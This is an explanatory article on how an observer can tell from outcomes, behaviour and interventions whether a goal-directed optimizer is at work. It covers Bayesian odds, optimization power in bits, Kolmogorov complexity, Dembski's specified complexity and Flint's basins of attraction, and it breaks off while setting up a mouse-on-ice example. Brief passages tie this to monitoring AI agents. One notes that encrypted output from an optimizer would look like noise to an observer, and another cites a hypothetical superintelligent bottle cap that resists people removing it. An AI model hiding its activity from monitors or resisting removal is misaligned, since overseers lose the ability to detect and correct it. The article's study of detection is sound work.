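# Detecting a goal-directed optimizer from its effects on the environment

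## What it means to infer an optimizer from its effects

Detecting a goal-directed optimizer from its effects means deciding, from outcomes and outward behaviour alone, whether something has been steering events toward a goal. The observer knows what happened but not what caused it, and suspects that the events fit a goal too well to be accidental. The problem comes up in biology, philosophy of mind and, more recently, AI monitoring.

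Four examples show how much the cases differ. A stone falls to the ground. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees. A program wins at the board game Go. A website that has gone unedited for years suddenly fills with edits, and its owner can see the pages but not who or what is editing them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used versions of the first three examples, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain what separates them. Saying that the stone falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. A mechanical description of the Go program is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. The thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The website's owner has a harder job than in any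 of these cases because the owner doesn't yet know what kind of system is at work.

### Optimizers, baselines and targets

An *optimizer* is a process that makes outcomes that rank high on some ordering much more likely than they would be without it. To apply this definition, an observer must supply a baseline and a target. The *baseline* is the probability distribution over outcomes or behaviour that the observer expects without an optimizer. The *target* is the set or ordering of outcomes toward which the optimizer supposedly pushes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses both to measure *optimization power* in bits. An outcome scores ten bits if, under the baseline, the chance of an outcome ranking at least as high is 1 in 1,024.

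A poorly chosen baseline makes ordinary outcomes look like the work of an optimizer. If the stone were equally likely to end up at any height, then a stone on the ground would have hit a narrow target. A baseline that includes gravity makes that outcome almost certain, so it counts for almost zero bits. For the website, the baseline is the few edits that an abandoned site normally gets. The target is unknown and may be something the owner would never think to look for.

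The research group Dovetail, which works on the mathematical theory of agents, acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Most attempted definitions count a ball rolling into a valley as an optimizing system, because it ends in the same place from many starting points. Dovetail tends to accept this and reserves the word "agent" for more interesting cases. A bottle cap is a harder case because it drastically narrows where the water can go, yet hardly anyone would call it an optimizer.

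*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly within it. This excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, since its human designer did that. Under this definition, as the paper states, behaviour alone can never establish whether a system is an optimizer. An observer who cannot inspect the system's internals therefore needs a looser definition based on outcomes, and has to accept that it will count some objects like bottle caps as optimizers.

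### Optimization without an agent

A *goal-directed system*, or *agent*, is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by supposing that it pursues a goal. An optimizer need not be an agent. The standard example is natural selection, which Yudkowsky's essay *An Alien God* approaches through William Paley's argument that anyone who finds a watch in a desert can infer a watchmaker. A fox's jaws and a rabbit's legs look as purposeful as a watch, and Paley was right that pure chance would almost never produce them. But they arose from a correlation between genes and the number of their copies that reach the next generation, with no plan behind it.

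Natural selection has no foresight, so predictions that treat it as a planner fail wherever foresight would matter. Old elephants starve slowly after losing their last set of teeth. A planner with any concern for elephants would spare them this death, and could do so without reducing reproduction. A planner would also have put the light-sensitive cells at the front of the human retina, as a human engineer would. Selection could not do this, because no single mutation reroutes the whole retina and a half-rebuilt eye is blind. Biologists still make useful predictions by treating selection as if it maximized reproductive success, so under a purely predictive definition of agency, selection partly qualifies as an agent.

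Selection has also produced agents. Hubinger and colleagues describe most plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and humans as pursuing their own goals, which sometimes conflict with what evolution selected for, as when people decide not to have children. An observer who finds a highly improbable object therefore has evidence of an optimizer somewhere in its history, but the object itself might be either an agent or something inert, such as a bottle cap.

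### Devices, policies and a small grid

Instead of calling a system an agent, an observer can call it a *device* and describe what it does for each input, without mentioning a goal. For example, a thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent whose goal is to keep the room near the setting.

Orseau and colleagues use one notation for both kinds of description. At each step the system receives an input and returns an action, and the recorded sequence of inputs and actions is its *trajectory*. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A *utility function*, or *reward function*, represents a goal by giving each outcome a numerical score.

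A *Markov decision process* is the usual mathematical setting for these ideas. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A robot moves on a grid of five rows and seven columns. The state is the robot's cell, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row, and a charger is at the right end, six moves away. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, everything else gives 0, and a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the reward by a tenth for each step of delay. If the robot acts optimally after its first move, moving right first is worth 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. Bumping into the left wall first wastes one step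 and lowers the value to 0.53, and going up or down first wastes two and lowers it to 0.48. Right is the single best action all along the row, so a perfectly rational robot that seeks the charger goes straight across.

Few real systems always choose the best action. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by having the agent take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, where ε is the error rate.

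### The intentional stance

The definition of an agent as something that a goal helps to predict goes back to Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions, which Dennett calls the design stance. Someone with unlimited patience could trace the currents through the circuits, which is the physical stance. An opponent at the board instead assumes that the machine is rational and works out the best move given the goal of checkmate, the rules and the position. This is the *intentional stance*, in which a person predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in any other way.

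An outside observer can investigate whether a computer is an optimizer by checking whether the assumption that it wants something yields good predictions. This doesn't require settling whether the computer really wants anything.

The inference also needs a safeguard, because anyone can invent a goal after the fact. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to match. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove more generally that, within their framework, one can interpret every system with inputs and outputs as acting optimally toward some goal, though the goal may be trivial. Finding a goal that fits is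 therefore no evidence of an optimizer. The goal has to yield predictions that the observer could not get with less effort from a mechanical description.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical mechanism is likely to cover all of those behaviours and nothing else, but they share the goal of getting food.

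Researchers disagree about whether judgements of agency are objective. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which variables go into the causal model, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of a perspective rather than of the system.

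Dennett's answer to an earlier form of this worry seems good enough for detection. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body and so predict an order for 500 shares without mentioning a desire. They would still miss that countless other movements of fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order. Dennett holds that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it predicts is objective. Abel and colleagues are right that the choices come first, but two observers who make the same choices should get the same score.

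### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule converts predictive success into a degree of belief. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that the system is an agent divided by the probability that it is a device, before and after the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

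likelihood ratio = P(evidence | agent) ÷ P(evidence | device)

Suppose the robot makes six moves, all to the right, and arrives at the charger. A charger-seeker with an error rate of 0.1 does this with probability 0.9 to the sixth power, about 0.53. A device that picks among the four directions at random does it with probability 1 in 4,096. The likelihood ratio is about 2,200, so an observer who started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against an agent ends at roughly 2 to 1 in favour.

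A device with a faulty wheel, which moves right nine times in ten wherever it is, would produce the same six moves with the same probability as the charger-seeker. If the observer compares the charger-seeker with this device instead of the random one, the ratio is 1, and the moves no longer favor either explanation. The result therefore depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues deal with this by averaging over a large family of devices on one side of the comparison and a set of possible goals on the other.

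An outcome that is improbable under the baseline is evidence for an optimizer only if it would be more probable with an optimizer present. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives an example where it would be less probable. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a ten-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

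The prior odds matter just as much as the likelihood ratio, and they should reflect the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. If AI agents were secretly editing one abandoned website in a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2,200 would still leave odds of about 460 to 1 against any one site being edited by them.

### Three levels of access

The largest likelihood ratio an observer can hope for depends on what the observer can see and do. At the lowest level of access, the observer sees only final outcomes. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine of unknown purpose, with meshing gears and superconducting cables that carry heavy currents. Most random shapes would not mesh, and transmitting force is useful for many ends, so the visitor can infer an optimizer without guessing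 what the machine is ultimately for. This inference assumes that the makers' goals were somewhat stable, since goals that changed at random from moment to moment would leave nothing to recognize. Readers of the post correctly replied that evolution has also produced gears and electrical conductors, so the visitor cannot rule out an unintelligent optimizer from the machine alone.

At the next level, the observer has a full record of inputs and actions, and can check each action against the situation at the time. The observer can then tell whether the robot went straight to the charger or reached it by a long random walk, which its final position alone would not reveal. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate websites, computes 31 features from such logs, including repeated actions, loops and execution errors, to detect signs of failure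 without access to the model's internals.

However, a record of behavior covers only the situations that arose. One contributor to the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even if a goal has predicted everything an AI system has done so far, that does not explain why it should keep predicting its behavior in very different circumstances.

The highest level is the ability to carry out an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a system or its surroundings, made to see how behaviour responds. For example, an observer could put the robot back in the middle row and move the charger to the cell two above it. The charger-seeker would then go up with probability 0.9 at each step. The device with the faulty wheel would go up with probability 0.033, if it divides its remaining 0.1 probability evenly among the other three directions. Each upward move would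 give a likelihood ratio of 27 in favour of the charger-seeker, and two would give 729, whereas the original six moves could not distinguish the two hypotheses.

A reply in the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* offers much the same rule of thumb: a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting points and despite different obstacles. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to routinely study AI agents this way, by perturbing them as well as observing them.

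McGregor and colleagues assume an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, which is more than any experimenter could know. Even this observer may be unable to identify the goal, because several combinations of goal and belief can fit the same policy.

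## Scoring how improbable an outcome is

### Optimization power in bits

An observer who has only a final outcome can still calculate its optimization power, as Yudkowsky defines it in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The observer adds up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the actual one, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the total:

optimization power = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as the actual one | baseline)

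Suppose the robot on the grid starts five cells from the charger, and the observer ranks outcomes by how soon it arrives. The baseline is a robot that picks each move at random from the four directions. There are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, and only one of them, moving right five times, reaches the charger. A robot that gets there in five moves is in the top 1/1,024 of outcomes and scores 10 bits. A robot that takes a two-move detour arrives on the seventh move. A random robot gets there by the seventh move about once in 269 tries, so the detour lowers the score to 8.1 bits.

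Yudkowsky originally counted outcomes as if all were equally likely. The version above, which uses a baseline distribution, follows *Towards Measures of Optimisation* by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. The two versions agree when the baseline is uniform. For example, the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

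The score measures how improbable a result would be without an optimizer, not how hard it was to achieve. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the score also doesn't account for the number of attempts. A crude process that draws 1,024 outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically score around 10 bits. Similarly, an observer who examines 1,024 systems without optimizers has a 63% chance of finding at least one that scores 10 bits or more.

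A ranking of states also doesn't determine how to score a whole trajectory. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that with ranks alone, the only way to combine the ranks from many moments is to take some quantile of them, such as the worst or the median. The observer also has to choose which quantile to use.

Choosing the baseline is a bigger problem than any of these. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but expects to arrive, so if the baseline is what the visitor expects, the driver scores almost nothing. The driver gets a high score only if the visitor instead imagines a car that turns at random at each junction, which means removing the driver from an otherwise accurate picture of the world. An observer can do this only after deciding where the suspected optimizer is, so the score is better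 for checking a suspect than for finding one. Anomaly scores, which security teams use on logs, avoid part of this difficulty because they score any improbable event and don't need a target.

### Choosing the target afterwards

The main objection to the score is that an observer can choose the target after seeing the outcome. Any of the robot's 1,024 possible five-move sequences scores 10 bits if the observer ranks it first after seeing it occur. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, so it would score infinitely many bits. Dovetail, in *Defining optimization*, doesn't consider this a serious threat but expects any good definition to deal with it.

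The researcher Alex Altair answers the objection in *Draft: Detecting optimization* by comparing it to an old puzzle about coins. A fair coin produces 20 heads in a row with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 1,050,000, and any particular jumbled sequence of 20 flips is equally improbable. Yet people suspect the coin after 20 heads but not after a jumbled sequence.

The difference lies in the alternatives. Let p be the prior probability that the coin always lands heads, and suppose that otherwise it is fair. Bayes' rule gives:

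P(always heads | 20 heads) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × 2⁻²⁰)

If p is 1 in 10,000, the answer is about 99%. If p is 1 in a million, it is about 51%. The tosses multiply the odds by about a million in both cases, so even someone who thought such coins were extremely rare should now take seriously the possibility that this is one.

An observer could also hypothesize a coin rigged for one particular jumble, which would be certain to produce it. But there are 2²⁰ such coins. Suppose the observer gives a total probability of p to the coin being rigged in some way, and spreads it evenly over all of them, so that each starts with p × 2⁻²⁰. When a jumble appears, the posterior probability of the coin rigged to produce it is p. This equals the probability the observer gave to rigging before the tosses, so the tosses provide no evidence of rigging.

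The same applies to a target chosen after seeing the outcome. Specifying one of the robot's 1,024 sequences takes 10 bits, which cancels the 10 bits the sequence scores. Sometimes the cancellation is only partial. Suppose the owner of the abandoned website notices that all the new edits mention the same company, and that the chance of this for any given company is one in a billion, or about 30 bits. If any of a million companies would have struck the owner equally, specifying one takes about 20 bits. That leaves about 10 bits, which is weaker evidence than 30 bits but still counts.

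Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection and gave a similar answer. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. The observer uses some of the evidence to support the hypothesis that an optimizer exists, some to infer its target and some to infer its power. The observer must then be able to use the inferred optimizer to predict enough of the remaining evidence to offset the evidence already used. In practice, the website's owner could use the first batch of edits to guess the target and a second batch to test it. The second batch would need no penalty for the choice of target, because the owner would have fixed the target before seeing it.

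### The appeal to Kolmogorov complexity

Spreading the prior evenly over all possible riggings can't be quite right, because a coin that always lands heads is more plausible than one rigged to produce a particular jumbled sequence. Altair's general solution is to treat every computer program as a hypothesis and halve its weight for each extra bit of length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand heads has low complexity, because a short program can print "heads" a thousand times. The first thousand binary digits of pi look random to almost everyone, but their complexity is also low.

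Few sequences of 1,000 coin tosses can be printed by a program of 900 bits or less. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sequences but fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ such programs. The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence one of these programs can print is therefore below 2⁻⁹⁹.

The observer can subtract the complexity from the improbability to get a net score:

net score = −log₂ P(outcome | baseline) − complexity of the outcome

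If the baseline is correct and no program is the beginning of another, the chance of a net score of k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This holds even if the observer notices the pattern only after seeing the outcome, because subtracting the program's length already accounts for every pattern that a program can describe.

Altair's draft omits the step of showing that pushing a system toward a computable target makes its state more compressible, but a counting argument supplies most of it. Suppose there are 2ⁿ equally likely states and the actual one scores k bits. Anyone who has the ranking can identify the state by its position, which takes only n − k bits. A full description must also include a program for the ranking, so it is shorter than n bits only if k is larger than the length of that program plus a small overhead. The more complicated the target, the larger k must be before the optimization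 shows up as compressibility, and it may not show up at all.

For the robot, a program describing the grid and the charger might take 200 bits, so a single straight run scoring 10 bits is little evidence of a goal. A hundred such runs would score 1,000 bits, or 800 after subtracting the program's 200. But "always move right" is an even shorter description of the same runs, so the compression shows only that the robot isn't moving at random. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a coin that always lands heads can be described without saying it wants to land heads. He thinks a goal becomes the better description when disturbances make the steps unpredictable but leave the final outcome predictable.

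Altair expects real optimizers to have simple targets, because an optimizer that stores its ordering must be physically larger than the ordering and is itself only part of the system. This argument is reasonable for a machine with an explicit goal, but it doesn't cover natural selection, which stores no ordering. Even a target that is small compared with the world could be far too complicated for an observer to describe.

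No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a programmer could use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Apart from the complexity calculator, this second program would be only a few lines long, so if the calculator were of ordinary size, the whole program would be far shorter than a million bits. Yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. If the calculator were very long, the programmer could replace a million with a larger number.

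An observer can still find upper limits on the data's complexity, which is no greater than the length of any program that prints the data. A longer search may find a shorter program, but the observer can't know when to stop, because some of the untested programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. A pattern can therefore be evidence against randomness, but failing to find one never shows that the data is random. For example, if an optimizer produced only encrypted messages, an observer without the key would mistake them for noise.

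### Charging a goal for its length

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, applies the same accounting to a policy instead of an outcome. To rule out contrived goals, such as doing exactly what the policy does, Kosoy subtracts the length of the goal from the score. The observer considers a candidate goal together with a candidate set of prior beliefs about the environment, and calculates:

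score = length of the shortest policy that does at least as well − length of the goal and beliefs

The first term is the length of the shortest program for any policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the observed policy under those beliefs. The observed policy's final score is its highest score across all combinations of goal and beliefs.

Suppose a control program is 10,000 bits long, its goal and beliefs take 800 bits to write down, and no program under 9,000 bits would do as well. Its score is then at least 8,200 bits. The contrived goal of doing exactly what this program does would give a score near zero, because that goal has to contain the program and so would take about 10,000 bits to write down. A thermostat also scores near zero, because its rule is about as short as its goal.

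Once the goal and beliefs are fixed, Kosoy's measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies as the outcomes and a baseline that makes policies with longer programs less probable. It therefore supplies both things that Yudkowsky's observer had to supply, but it needs much more information. The observer must know how the system would respond to every possible history, as well as several Kolmogorov complexities, which no one can compute.

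One reader noticed that, more surprisingly, a program can clearly be an agent and still get a low score, because explicit search algorithms are short. A program that plays Go by examining every possible continuation takes few lines of code and, with unlimited time, plays perfectly. The shortest policy that plays as well as any given Go program is therefore short, so the given program gets a low score. Kosoy agrees and regards the simple version as a toy model. A more realistic version would also penalize computing time, so that an exhaustive search of Go, which no real computer could finish, would no longer count as a simple substitute.

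### Limits on any measure of optimization

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that would do for optimization what Claude Shannon's theory of communication did for information, which had been a vague idea before Shannon gave it standard units. In their set-up, an action changes the probabilities of various outcomes from a baseline distribution to a new one, and a utility function gives the value of each outcome. They list six formal requirements for the amount of optimization that the action represents:

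- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change it only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.
- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- It is zero if the action leaves expected utility where it was.
- An action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
- The score for choosing at random between two actions is the average of their scores, weighted by how likely each is.

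The second and third requirements exist because the units and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird, and in particular that it not simply restate expected utility.

They prove that a measure meets the first six requirements if and only if it is expected utility under the new distribution, shifted so that the baseline scores zero, with units chosen by some continuous rule. They call this moderately strong evidence, but not a complete proof, that no such measure can also meet the seventh, because a very clever choice of units might still produce something interesting.

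Yudkowsky's score meets only the second, third and sixth requirements. In one example, three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. Another gives a 50% chance each of the worst and best outcomes, for an expected utility of 2 and a score of 0.79 bits. The second action scores higher despite its lower expected utility because the score uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another.

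*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tries replacing the share of baseline probability with a share of baseline utility, measured upward from the worst outcome. This makes the score depend on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0 and 1. Achieving the better one scores zero bits, since all the utility above the minimum comes from that outcome. Adding an impossible third outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to almost 1 bit. Such an addition moves the score toward Yudkowsky's original score, although the paper describes it as making the score arbitrarily low.

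Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up only the averaging requirement. It defines the amount of optimization as the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would have produced an equally good expected result. The size of the disturbance is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If heads is the better result, weighting a fair coin so that it lands heads three times in four counts as 0.21 bits. Guaranteeing heads counts as infinitely many bits, which is hard to accept because someone can do it by placing the coin heads up on a table.

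These results matter more for comparing optimizers than for detecting them. A system that scores 40 bits isn't necessarily a stronger optimizer than one that scores 30. But an observer who only wants to know whether an optimizer was present needs a likelihood ratio, not a perfect unit of achievement. MacDermott's later paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), instead measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour.

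### Specified complexity

William Dembski, a mathematician and theologian, had already tried to infer purpose from improbability and pattern together. He is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of an intelligent designer. In *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, he traces the term *specified complexity* to the biologist Leslie Orgel, who introduced it in 1973 to distinguish three kinds of structure. A salt crystal is repetitive, a mixture of random polymers is disordered, and a DNA sequence that codes for a protein is neither.

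In Dembski's usage, "complex" means improbable and "specified" means fitting a pattern that the observer could have given independently of the event. He compares this to an archer hitting a target already on the wall, rather than painting a target around the arrow. The observer lists the chance processes and natural laws that might explain the event, and infers design if the pattern is too improbable under all of them. Dembski uses a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, or about 498 bits, as a universal threshold.

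The best known critique is by Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*. One of its examples is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official and a Democrat who was supposed to assign ballot positions fairly but put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. A fair coin would do at least this well for the Democrats about once in 52 billion tries, an improbability of 35.6 bits. This rules out a fair coin, but Dembski goes further and infers design. Elsberry and Shallit reply that Caputo might have been using a two-headed coin by accident, and that a record of whether there was frost on each of 41 nights in Tucson, with only one frost, could contain exactly the same sequence.

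Dembski also changes baselines from case to case. Richard Dawkins wrote a program that starts with 28 random characters and reaches the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL" by repeated mutation and selection. If every string of 28 letters and spaces is equally likely, the line has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁰ and scores 133 bits. If the program is taken as given, the line is certain to appear, so it scores zero. Elsberry and Shallit show that Dembski uses the score of zero to argue that the program creates no complexity, but uses the score of 133 bits when he describes the line as specified complexity.

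Dembski's patterns can be equally loose. One example is a string of 1,000 binary digits, based on the alien signal in the film *Contact*, that supposedly encodes the prime numbers from 2 to 89. Elsberry and Shallit checked the string as he printed it and found that it leaves out 59, so it doesn't fit the pattern that was supposed to identify it independently.

Dembski's main biological example is the flagellum, the whip-like tail with which the bacterium *E. coli* swims. He estimates the probability that its proteins would all originate, come together in one place and fall into the right arrangement. The estimate is very sensitive to its assumption that about ten different proteins could substitute for each one in the flagellum. Elsberry and Shallit calculate that changing ten to eleven alters the result by about eleven orders of magnitude. With 22 or more, the probability rises above Dembski's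 threshold.

But better numbers would not fix the argument, because its baseline is wrong. Dembski calculates the chance that the flagellum assembled at random, which no reputable biologist proposes. His baseline leaves out natural selection, which keeps useful intermediate stages and builds on them, so showing that random assembly is extremely improbable gives no reason to reject selection. Dembski defends the omission by claiming that the flagellum cannot work without all its parts, so there could be no useful intermediate stages. Elsberry and Shallit respond that biologists have proposed stepwise routes, and that researchers keep finding flagella that work without some of the supposedly essential parts, as well as related proteins in other organisms.

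If an optimizer need not be an agent, then natural selection is one, and the flagellum is evidence of an optimizer. Dembski's mistake is to conclude that the optimizer must have been intelligent. His method makes this mistake easy because it only eliminates alternatives. It does not involve estimating how probable the flagellum would be if a designer had made it, so anyone using it will infer design whenever the true cause is missing from the list of alternatives.

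### Crystals and other simple order

The compressibility test also gives false positives for crystals if the baseline treats all arrangements of molecules as equally likely. A salt crystal repeats a small unit, so a short program can describe it, and random placement would almost never produce it. One contributor to the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives ice as an example of a state with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, so a freezing pond would score very high on this test.

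The test also does badly on objects that barely compress, such as genomes. Elsberry and Shallit report that researchers trying to compress DNA sequences had managed only slight reductions. Compression alone would therefore rank a grain of salt far above a genome, even though billions of years of selection produced the genome. Under the counting argument, this can happen because what makes a genome good depends on an organism's whole way of life, so describing the target may take more bits than selection has contributed.

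If the baseline includes the laws of chemistry and a cooling solution, regular salt crystals are almost certain to form, so their improbability drops to nearly zero and their net score is no longer positive. Dembski makes the same correction for ice crystals, which he attributes to physical necessity. But the correction works only for processes that the observer already understands. Elsberry and Shallit give the example of snowflakes. When they wrote, physicists could explain six-sided snowflakes but had no detailed explanation for the triangular ones that form under certain rare conditions, so Dembski's method would have attributed the six-sided ones to nature and the triangular ones to a designer.

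They list several other natural patterns with the same problem. Mineral deposits called dendrites look so much like plants that people mistake them for fossils. Fungi grow outward in rings up to 200 metres across, and repeated freezing and thawing sorts stones into circles and polygons. Another option is to accept all of these as optimizers, as Dovetail does with the ball that rolls into a valley. That would be consistent, but an observer looking for agents would then have a very long list of candidates.

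Astronomers faced this problem in 1967, when Jocelyn Bell discovered a radio source that pulsed every 1.337 seconds. Her team once tracked the signal for 30 minutes, or about 1,340 pulses. It was highly regular and very improbable under any baseline the team had. They named it LGM-1, for "little green men", and considered both intelligent and natural sources. Measurements of parallax, the apparent shift of an object as the Earth moves, ruled out a source on Earth. The team then found similar signals from widely separated parts of the sky. This made a single intelligent sender less likely, and they thought it implausible that several had sent such signals independently. Astronomers now attribute the pulses to spinning neutron stars.

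## Interfering with the system to see what it defends

An observer who can disturb a system, as astronomers could not do with the pulsars, has more options than watching it. One is to push the system away from the outcome it usually reaches and see whether it comes back.

### Recovery from disturbances

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses this idea to define an *optimizing system* as one that moves from any state in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, toward a much smaller set of target states, and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. Unlike Yudkowsky's score, which needs only one outcome, this definition depends on what would happen after various disturbances, so an observer has to run the system more than once or understand it well enough to predict the results.

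Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if their data were changed this way. Flint says that the guess can be any number, which isn't quite right. With the step size in the essay, the program returns to 1.414 from any positive number up to about 15.8. From −1 it goes to −1.414, and from 23 it overshoots by more each time and never settles. An observer who tried only small positive numbers would identify the target correctly but overestimate its basin (the set of numbers from which the program reaches it).

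Many systems settle without having a target in this sense. Billiard balls come to rest, but moving one while they are rolling changes where they stop. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in a new one.

A ball in a valley meets the definition, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and rolls back if someone lifts it partway up. A thermostat, taken together with its heater and room, also qualifies, because the room returns to 20 degrees after someone opens and shuts a window. A growing tree qualifies too, since many trees will sprout again and grow to full size after someone strips their leaves, cuts off their branches or even fells them at the base.

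A bottle cap is not an optimizer under Flint's definition, because nothing brings spilled water back. The cap only keeps the water within the set of states where it started. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* used this example against definitions that compare the world with and without a system. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so such a definition counts the cap as optimizing for water in the bottle. An observer who sees only outcomes may have to count it as an optimizer too, but one who can spill some water can rule this out by seeing that the water doesn't return.

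The verdict on the ball is the hardest of the four to accept. Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. The target is the same, but the system with the robot withstands many more kinds of disturbance. One of Filan's readers makes the same point with a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own manufacturing arms. It would stay on the bottle in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including when people were trying to remove it.

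It seems right to call a tree an optimizing system, as long as that doesn't mean "agent". Flint argues that a tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. DNA is an obvious candidate for the optimizing part, but it can do nothing without the cells around it, and every cell has a copy.

Grouping the thermostat with the ball hides an important difference in what Flint calls *retargetability*, which is how easily someone could give a system a new target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can send a robot to a different destination, but no tiny change will make a ball settle halfway up a slope. Trees are in between, because giving one a different leaf shape would require editing the DNA in all its cells. A thermostat is closer to the robot than to the ball because it has a dial.

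A later reviewer of the essay objects that its definition is just that of an *attractor*, a standard term in the mathematics of systems that change over time. The reviewer defines agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without that condition, the reviewer argues, the definition counts runaway global warming as optimizing for higher temperatures and puts it in the same category as dangerous AI.

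### Changing what the actions do

A thermostat corrects for an open window but not for a change in what its switch does. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat turns the cooler on when the room gets cold and leaves it on as the room gets colder.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

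Adding a second layer to an ordinary causal diagram makes the definition precise. The first layer contains variables that describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way an animal turns. For each of these, the second layer contains a *mechanism variable*, which describes the rule that produces it. The mechanism variable for a decision is the agent's policy.

An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that changing the first rule changes the second. Researchers usually assume that no such arrows exist, which is reasonable for physical laws. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the rule relating altitude to temperature is the same in all of them. A policy is different because an agent chooses it for its consequences, which depend on the other rules.

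### The mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

The first layer has three variables: the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the distribution of the cheese. The experimenter can change the last two, and the mouse's best choice changes as follows:

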